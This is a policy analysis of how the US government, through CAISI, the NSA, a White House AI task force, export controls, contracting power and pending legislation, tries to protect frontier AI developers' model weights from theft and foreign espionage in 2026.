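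CAISI is small for the number of jobs that presidents and commerce secretaries have given it. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in fiscal year 2024. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, so the money would have to cover much more than salaries, including computing power for tests. At the same rate, $10 million would support about 22 people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also supports a much larger CAISI and suggested $50 million to $100 million.

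IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside AI companies, and pay companies for security work. Those staff would notice weak protection of model weights much sooner than officials who only test finished models, but they would also be attractive targets for foreign spies.

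The NSA has some of the government's best technical talent, but its AI Security Center needs that talent for several jobs. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defense contractors. NSPM-11 put the AI Security Center in charge of the NSA's partnerships with AI companies. According to Horizon, it also works with CAISI on testing models and advises a study of how to run commercial models on the most highly classified systems. Few people understand both large AI models and foreign hackers, and those who do would be useful for all three jobs.

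### Tasks that depend on new money

NSPM-11, like most directives, applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The clause restates an existing limit, since the Constitution lets the government spend only what Congress has appropriated and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing more. It also gives an agency a legitimate reason to leave an expensive task unfinished.

The Energy Department's part in the plan for computing resources includes commissioning new high-security computing facilities for national security work. The department can design them with its existing staff, but it can't build them or buy thousands of chips without money that Congress has approved for such purposes. When Trump signed the memorandum in June 2026, Congress was already working on budgets for fiscal year 2027. The next regular budget request would normally reach Congress in February 2027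 and fund work from October 2027, almost 16 months after the memorandum.

The department could move faster by shifting money from other programs, but Congress limits such transfers. In its 2 June order, the White House similarly told the budget office to check whether existing grants could support AI tools for finding software flaws.

IFP wants the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and test them at a government facility of this kind. Private developers could then learn which measures work before paying for them.

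Other forms of protection need very little new money. Passing on a warning that the NSA already has, for example, takes a few hours of an official's time. Even joint exercises are fairly cheap. If six government experts spent a month testing one company's defenses, and the government did this twice a year for ten companies, the work would take 120 person-months a year, or ten full-time staff. Finding ten people with the necessary skills would be harder than funding them.

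### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as director of national intelligence, in charge. Its mandate is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It must also consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

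Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with three other officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

| Member | Ordinary job | Possible use against espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Can ask intelligence agencies to collect and share warnings |
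| Emil Michael, vice chair | Pentagon's chief technology officer | Is building a system for AI companies to report breaches |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Could tell rivals what they may share without breaking antitrust law |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Can recruit technical experts for agencies |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Can press agencies and companies to act |
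| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Oversees sanctions and the clearinghouse for software flaws |

The group has a good mix of powers, and Clayton is a sensible chair if stopping foreign spies is one of its aims. But the announced mandate does not mention espionage, and neither the FBI director nor the head of CISA is among the named members.

CISA's absence drew attention immediately. On 5 October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had no visible role in the project. Four weeks later, experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The absence matters more for the power and telecommunications companies that supply AI developers' data centers than for the developers, which can deal with the NSA, because CISA has spent years building relationships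 with those companies.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This set a 120-day deadline, which falls on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Theft of model weights could fit under the first or last heading, but the advisers might not examine it. In June the council's members included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Any strict security rules the council proposed would affect both men's businesses.

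Michael's reporting system is the most relevant work so far. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The four leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". A company that discovered a foreign intruder near its model weights would presumably have to use the system. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report an intrusion. The description also covers only reports from companies to the government, not government warnings to companies.

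Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI employee placed a recording device in an executive conference room, and Clayton has publicly linked the case to competition in AI, according to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026). If the allegation is true, it shows an insider risk that better network security would not fix. Clayton's comment suggests that he takes the problem seriously, but it is not evidence that the task force has acted on it.

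Since then the task force has concentrated on the White House accord with AI companies. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and on 3 December the task force met executives from the six companies to set deadlines, as The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reported.

### Too many points of contact

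Responsibility for AI security has been spread widely among agencies and keeps moving, a problem the task force could solve. The National Security Council staff would normally coordinate work like this, but the June order gave the council no role, and its head, Marco Rubio, was also secretary of state at the time. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the order's drafting with only a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists had recently left. The Treasury, which had done little on AI policy before 2026, received two major tasks.

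A developer that finds an engineer has copied part of a model to a server abroad might call the FBI about the engineer, the NSA about the server, and CISA about the flaw that allowed the copying. It might also need to file a report through Michael's system and tell its usual contact at CAISI. Each agency has a good reason to want the information, but a small company could lose a day deciding whom to call first.

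In November the Justice Department added a similarly named unit, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Its job is to ensure the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). That wording could include foreign spies. The unit may bring more prosecutors to the problem, but companies now have to distinguish between two federal AI task forces.

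Experts disagree about who should lead. IFP wants the Commerce Department to lead the government's work on frontier AI, with CAISI as its center of expertise and the NSA advising companies on security. It also wants the FBI, NSA and CIA to track spies together and strengthen companies' own counterintelligence. They could do this partly by misleading the spies, such as by letting them steal worthless files. IFP's division of work makes sense because CAISI specializes in AI models and the FBI, NSA and CIA have experience with foreign spies, but NSPM-11 divided the work differently.

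The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, contains a section on an intelligence community counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. Such an office could put people with access to classified warnings in the same department as CAISI's staff.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the task force to leave much of the work to industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that Clayton will encourage the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization, like the one for stockbrokers that Clayton oversaw as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that companies left to themselves would probably measure only whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its abilities are, and how well people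 can control it. None of these shows how well a company guards its weights. Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory or a federally funded research center bring the security agencies' concerns into the standards. That would help most if the agencies listed theft among those concerns.

### Who checks the work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly examined whether they follow directives on AI. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked in Biden's 2023 order, though many of these were easy to verify, such as convening a council. Agencies did worse when GAO examined the quality of their work. In December 2023 it found that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting any AI uses had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data for the lists of uses required by an order Trump signed in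 2020.

This difference matters for counterintelligence because an auditor can easily establish whether agencies formed partnerships under NSPM-11 on time, but not whether the partnerships made theft less likely. By September 2025, GAO had counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide effects, so auditors also have to divide their time between vague tasks and dozens of clearer ones.

Inspectors general, who investigate from inside their departments, can examine secret work more easily, but the public may learn little from their reports. The Pentagon inspector general's 2025 evaluation of how the department protects academic research, for example, is partly classified. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. Both departments later received tasks under NSPM-11. The inspectors general's offices continued to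 work, but a new inspector general may hesitate to tell a president that an order has failed.

### The case for smaller agencies

The administration argues that agencies had drifted from their main jobs and can do those jobs better with fewer people. At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, Kristi Noem, the first homeland security secretary of Trump's second term, said CISA should be "smaller, more nimble". Gabbard likewise called ODNI bloated. In July 2026 the White House presented GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software flaws, in which CISA took part, as proof of what the government could do with "existing authorities and resources".

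Trump also wants to bring in outside talent. His June order expands cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a program that places technologists in agencies for limited periods. NSPM-11 adds a reserve of vetted AI experts whom agencies can call on. These programs could help with short projects, such as checking a data center's design, but they are less suited to counterintelligence, where an official may need a security clearance and several years to earn a company's trust.

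The agencies' recent work partly supports the administration's case, more for written advice than for regular contact with individual developers. In the autumn of 2026, after its losses, CISA helped produce the advisory on distillation and the guidance on AI agents. A small group of experts can write a good document that every company can use, but the overdue AI information-sharing center would need staff to receive and answer reports every day.

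The developers are meanwhile hiring some of the people the government needs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign states. A former CIA officer inside a company may notice a foreign agent approaching an engineer sooner than anyone in Washington, and will know whom to call. But the agency loses that officer's experience, and developers that can't afford to hire former officers depend even more on the officials who remain.

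## What a president can and cannot do without Congress

President Trump could order the NSA to offer AI companies help because the agency works for him. A president has no general authority over private developers, so one who wants a developer to guard its model weights better has to persuade it or use a law that gives the president power over some part of its business. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had passed no law allowing it.

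Several existing laws give presidents some power over AI developers. Congress wrote none of them to protect model weights, so each covers only part of the problem.

### What four kinds of law could require

| Power | What it covers | Security duty it could create | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Technology that goes abroad or to a foreign national in the United States | Keep model weights from foreign nationals who have no license | Americans with access |
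| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, after the president declares an emergency | Check foreign customers' identities; avoid certain customers or equipment | Security inside the company |
| Investment screening | Foreign takeovers and some smaller investments | Limit what the investor can see; accept audits | Developers without foreign investors |
| Contracting | Companies that sell to the government | Meet a security standard written into the contract | Developers that turn down the work |

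The Defense Production Act is another possibility, though critics dispute whether it allows the government to demand regular reports on model security.

Export control law is the best fit for model weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for this law because they are the technology itself.

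If Commerce put model weights on its control list, a developer would have to identify employees who were foreign nationals and keep them away from the weights until it had licenses. Commerce could attach conditions to those licenses, such as a written plan for controlling access. But export law mainly punishes companies that hand over technology without permission. A developer that loses its weights to hackers has not obviously exported anything, so the law gives it little reason to strengthen its network. Rozenshtein also warns that the control would make it very hard for American developers to attract foreign researchers.

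Emergency economic powers cover more kinds of transaction, and Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But Congress has barred presidents from using these powers to restrict "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one litigant has argued that this exemption covers AI models. A president could probably use these powers to stop a developer from installing network equipment made by a foreign adversary, but it would be much harder to use them to limit how many of the developer's American employees can copy a file.

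The Committee on Foreign Investment can exert more control over a company's daily operations. It can approve a deal on the condition that the company appoint a security officer the government trusts, restrict entry to certain buildings and pay for outside audits. A developer can avoid these conditions by raising money only from Americans.

### Ordering a company to vet its staff

Suppose a frontier developer has 300 employees who can copy its model weights. Sixty of them are foreign nationals without permanent residence, and 40 others, all Americans, work on a Pentagon contract. The president orders the company to let the FBI vet all 300 and to meet a specific NIST security standard.

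The order would bind the FBI and NIST but not the company, which could decline all 300 checks the FBI would have to prepare for.

The Pentagon could use its contract to require vetting for the 40 employees who work on it and the NIST standard for the systems they use. Commerce could put the weights on its control list and make background checks a condition of the licenses for the 60 foreign nationals. Together, the two departments could require vetting for 100 of the 300 employees. The other 200 are Americans and permanent residents who do no government work, and neither law gives the president a straightforward way to require checks on them.

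The security standard is a little easier. If Commerce made it a condition of the 60 licenses, the company would probably apply it to everyone, because all 300 use the same servers. But the company could instead move the 60 to other work and ignore the standard.

Employment law limits how even a willing company can vet its staff. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin, and immigration law separately bars most hiring preferences for citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. An employer that buys a background report needs the person's written permission and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Another law stops most private employers from using lie detector tests, which American intelligence agencies use on their own staff.

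An executive directive can affect whether companies are liable for discrimination when they vet workers. The Civil Rights Act has an exception for jobs that are subject to a national security program under a statute or an executive order. Immigration law lets an employer insist on citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A president who set up a formal vetting program for frontier developers might therefore protect participating companies from some discrimination claims, but could not force companies to take part. NSPM-11 probably doesn't provide this protection, because it lets agencies help with vetting but sets no requirement for any job at a private company.

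### Sharing warnings between rivals

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI developers' lawyers worry that sharing information about attackers could look like one. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is using 500 fake accounts to distill Anthropic's models. If Anthropic sent OpenAI the payment details, OpenAI might block the same customer within an hour, but a cautious lawyer might see two rivals agreeing to refuse a customer.

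According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of this kind would probably survive in court, where judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. But each exchange would need its own legal analysis, which is too slow when an attacker can open new accounts in minutes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have coordinated to some extent through an industry group they belong to, the Frontier Model Forum. But Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared about distillation.

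The administration could remove much of this doubt without Congress. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation and other threats to AI security. Issuing one would take little effort and seems an obvious step for an administration that promised in April to help companies coordinate. But later officials could withdraw the statement, and private companies could still sue. Just Security therefore also recommends that Congress write the protection into law.

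Congress did that for ordinary hacking threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes an exemption from antitrust law. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the act through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In November they told Congress that AI had made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision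 on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

Short extensions are better than a lapse, but they make planning hard. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called them "counterproductive" in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). A developer that spends three months building a system to exchange warnings with its rivals can't be sure the legal protection will still exist when the system is ready.

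The act also covers some threats better than others. It clearly covers the internet address of a hacker's server, and less certainly a list of paying accounts that a laboratory uses for distillation. It hardly covers a suspicion that an engineer has been meeting a foreign official, and it requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to a cyber threat. Even a permanent renewal would therefore do little to help developers warn each other about insiders.

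### The export restriction on Anthropic

The clearest test of presidential power came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. This letter required a license for any foreign national's use of the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

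Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown. One was a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground was an odd basis for a worldwide restriction, since ordinary Fable users in countries such as Canada pose no obvious risk of that kind.

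The more serious doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer types a question and gets an answer, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

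Commerce might reply that a customer with access can distill the model. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the export rules treat finished software more leniently than its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the code from the software. Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a hacking tool. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to block every answer.

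An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The courts may therefore never decide whether the letter was legal.

Lutnick still obtained commitments from Anthropic in exchange for lifting the restriction. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the restriction if Anthropic broke its commitments. They were probably the closest thing to a security duty that the government obtained from a single developer that year. They seem to be aimed at people who misuse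 the models, though a break-in by spies might well count as malicious activity.

The letter also showed how badly export controls work against theft. It initially cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been fixing the flaw that worried the government. On 26 June Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls only work where officials can track physical goods, because a license rule can make a company restrict its own staff's access, even though it will not stop a thief.

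### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The dispute over military uses of Claude tested the government's power as a customer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took three measures against Anthropic in late February and early March 2026. They designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record the government submitted to justify these measures "slim".

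The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to the Pentagon's own purchases. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 act on federal supply chains that gives a company 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for a review, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

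In August the California court ruled against the designation under the first law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but on 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation under the second by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

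The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws. Together they suggest that judges will give the government considerable freedom to choose its suppliers if it uses the right statute and can justify its choice.

They also leave the ban much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. The Justice Department told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon can decide what goes into its own systems, but this law doesn't let it stop a company from doing business elsewhere.

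A future president could use the same power to protect models from spies, by refusing to buy from developers that guard their weights poorly. The threat would work best on companies with large federal contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, a small sum for a leading developer. Anthropic was willing to lose that contract over two limits on how the military could use Claude, so it might also have risked the contract over a security rule it considered unworkable.

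### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's request to pause research on breaking encryption had no obvious legal force, yet it may have changed the companies' behavior more than either of the other two episodes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped such work at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic had been holding off since October.

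In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei also reported that it was unclear whether every company had stopped.

The NSA is now considering measures much closer to the vetting order in the example above. Its proposals include US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a chance for the agency to see any significant findings before others do. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or who would enforce them.

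The government would have difficulty finding a legal basis for keeping secret a proof that a company's model finds on the company's own computers. Its rules on classified information cover what it owns, produces or controls, and such a proof doesn't clearly qualify. Congress passed a law that keeps nuclear weapons designs secret no matter who comes up with them, but no comparable law covers cryptography. The NSA could ask the Commerce Department to use export controls, but that would raise the same doubts as the June letter. The government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

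Requiring clearances would also shut out many of the people doing the work, because the government rarely gives clearances to foreigners. One of the sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. He may be right in the long run, but keeping a method secret for six months could help if banks and governments used the time to replace vulnerable encryption.

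### Voluntary cooperation or a law

The cryptography pause is the best argument for the voluntary approach. A few companies and an intelligence agency dealt with the problem and kept it quiet for months. No legislator had foreseen it, and a statute written in 2024 would probably not have mentioned mathematics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions about such work.

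Trump made the same choice in writing in his order of 2 June 2026. The order's section on frontier models rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Alston & Bird points out. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

That sequence is the main problem with calling the system voluntary. A developer that received the NSA's request in the autumn knew that the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market in June, so it had good reason to agree even if it thought the request was unlawful or unwise. Under informal pressure, a company also has no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to, and the public cannot find out whether the government treats the president's critics more harshly than his friends.

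Some of the companies want a law too. In an essay published shortly before the June letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favoritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

A law seems a better way to protect against theft than relying on requests. The NSA can ask three companies to stop one kind of research, and it can easily ask them again. But guarding weights costs money every month and slows researchers' work, so companies always have an incentive to cut corners. A short statute could require each frontier developer to limit who can copy its weights, let outside experts attack its defenses once a year, and report any serious break-in. Agencies could still write and update the technical details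 with the companies. Congress would have to include a right of appeal, or the law could become another way to punish a company that had angered the president.

### What the pending bills would add

As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Their best-known provisions deal with what a model might do, and theft comes into them only indirectly. (The separate Model Theft Act is about distillation.)

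Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would be a weak basis for ordering a developer to protect its model weights. The new regulator's evaluators might still notice poor security and press the developer to fix it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator could refuse approval because of poor security, developers would have a strong reason to invest in security. But approval, like the reviews under Trump's June order, would come after spies had had a chance to steal the model, and a developer might never release the model that spies most want.

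The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would probably help most because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see who has access to a model's weights during development. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but this might not cover a stolen model that attacks a hospital on a spy's orders, because the spy intends the attack. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it.
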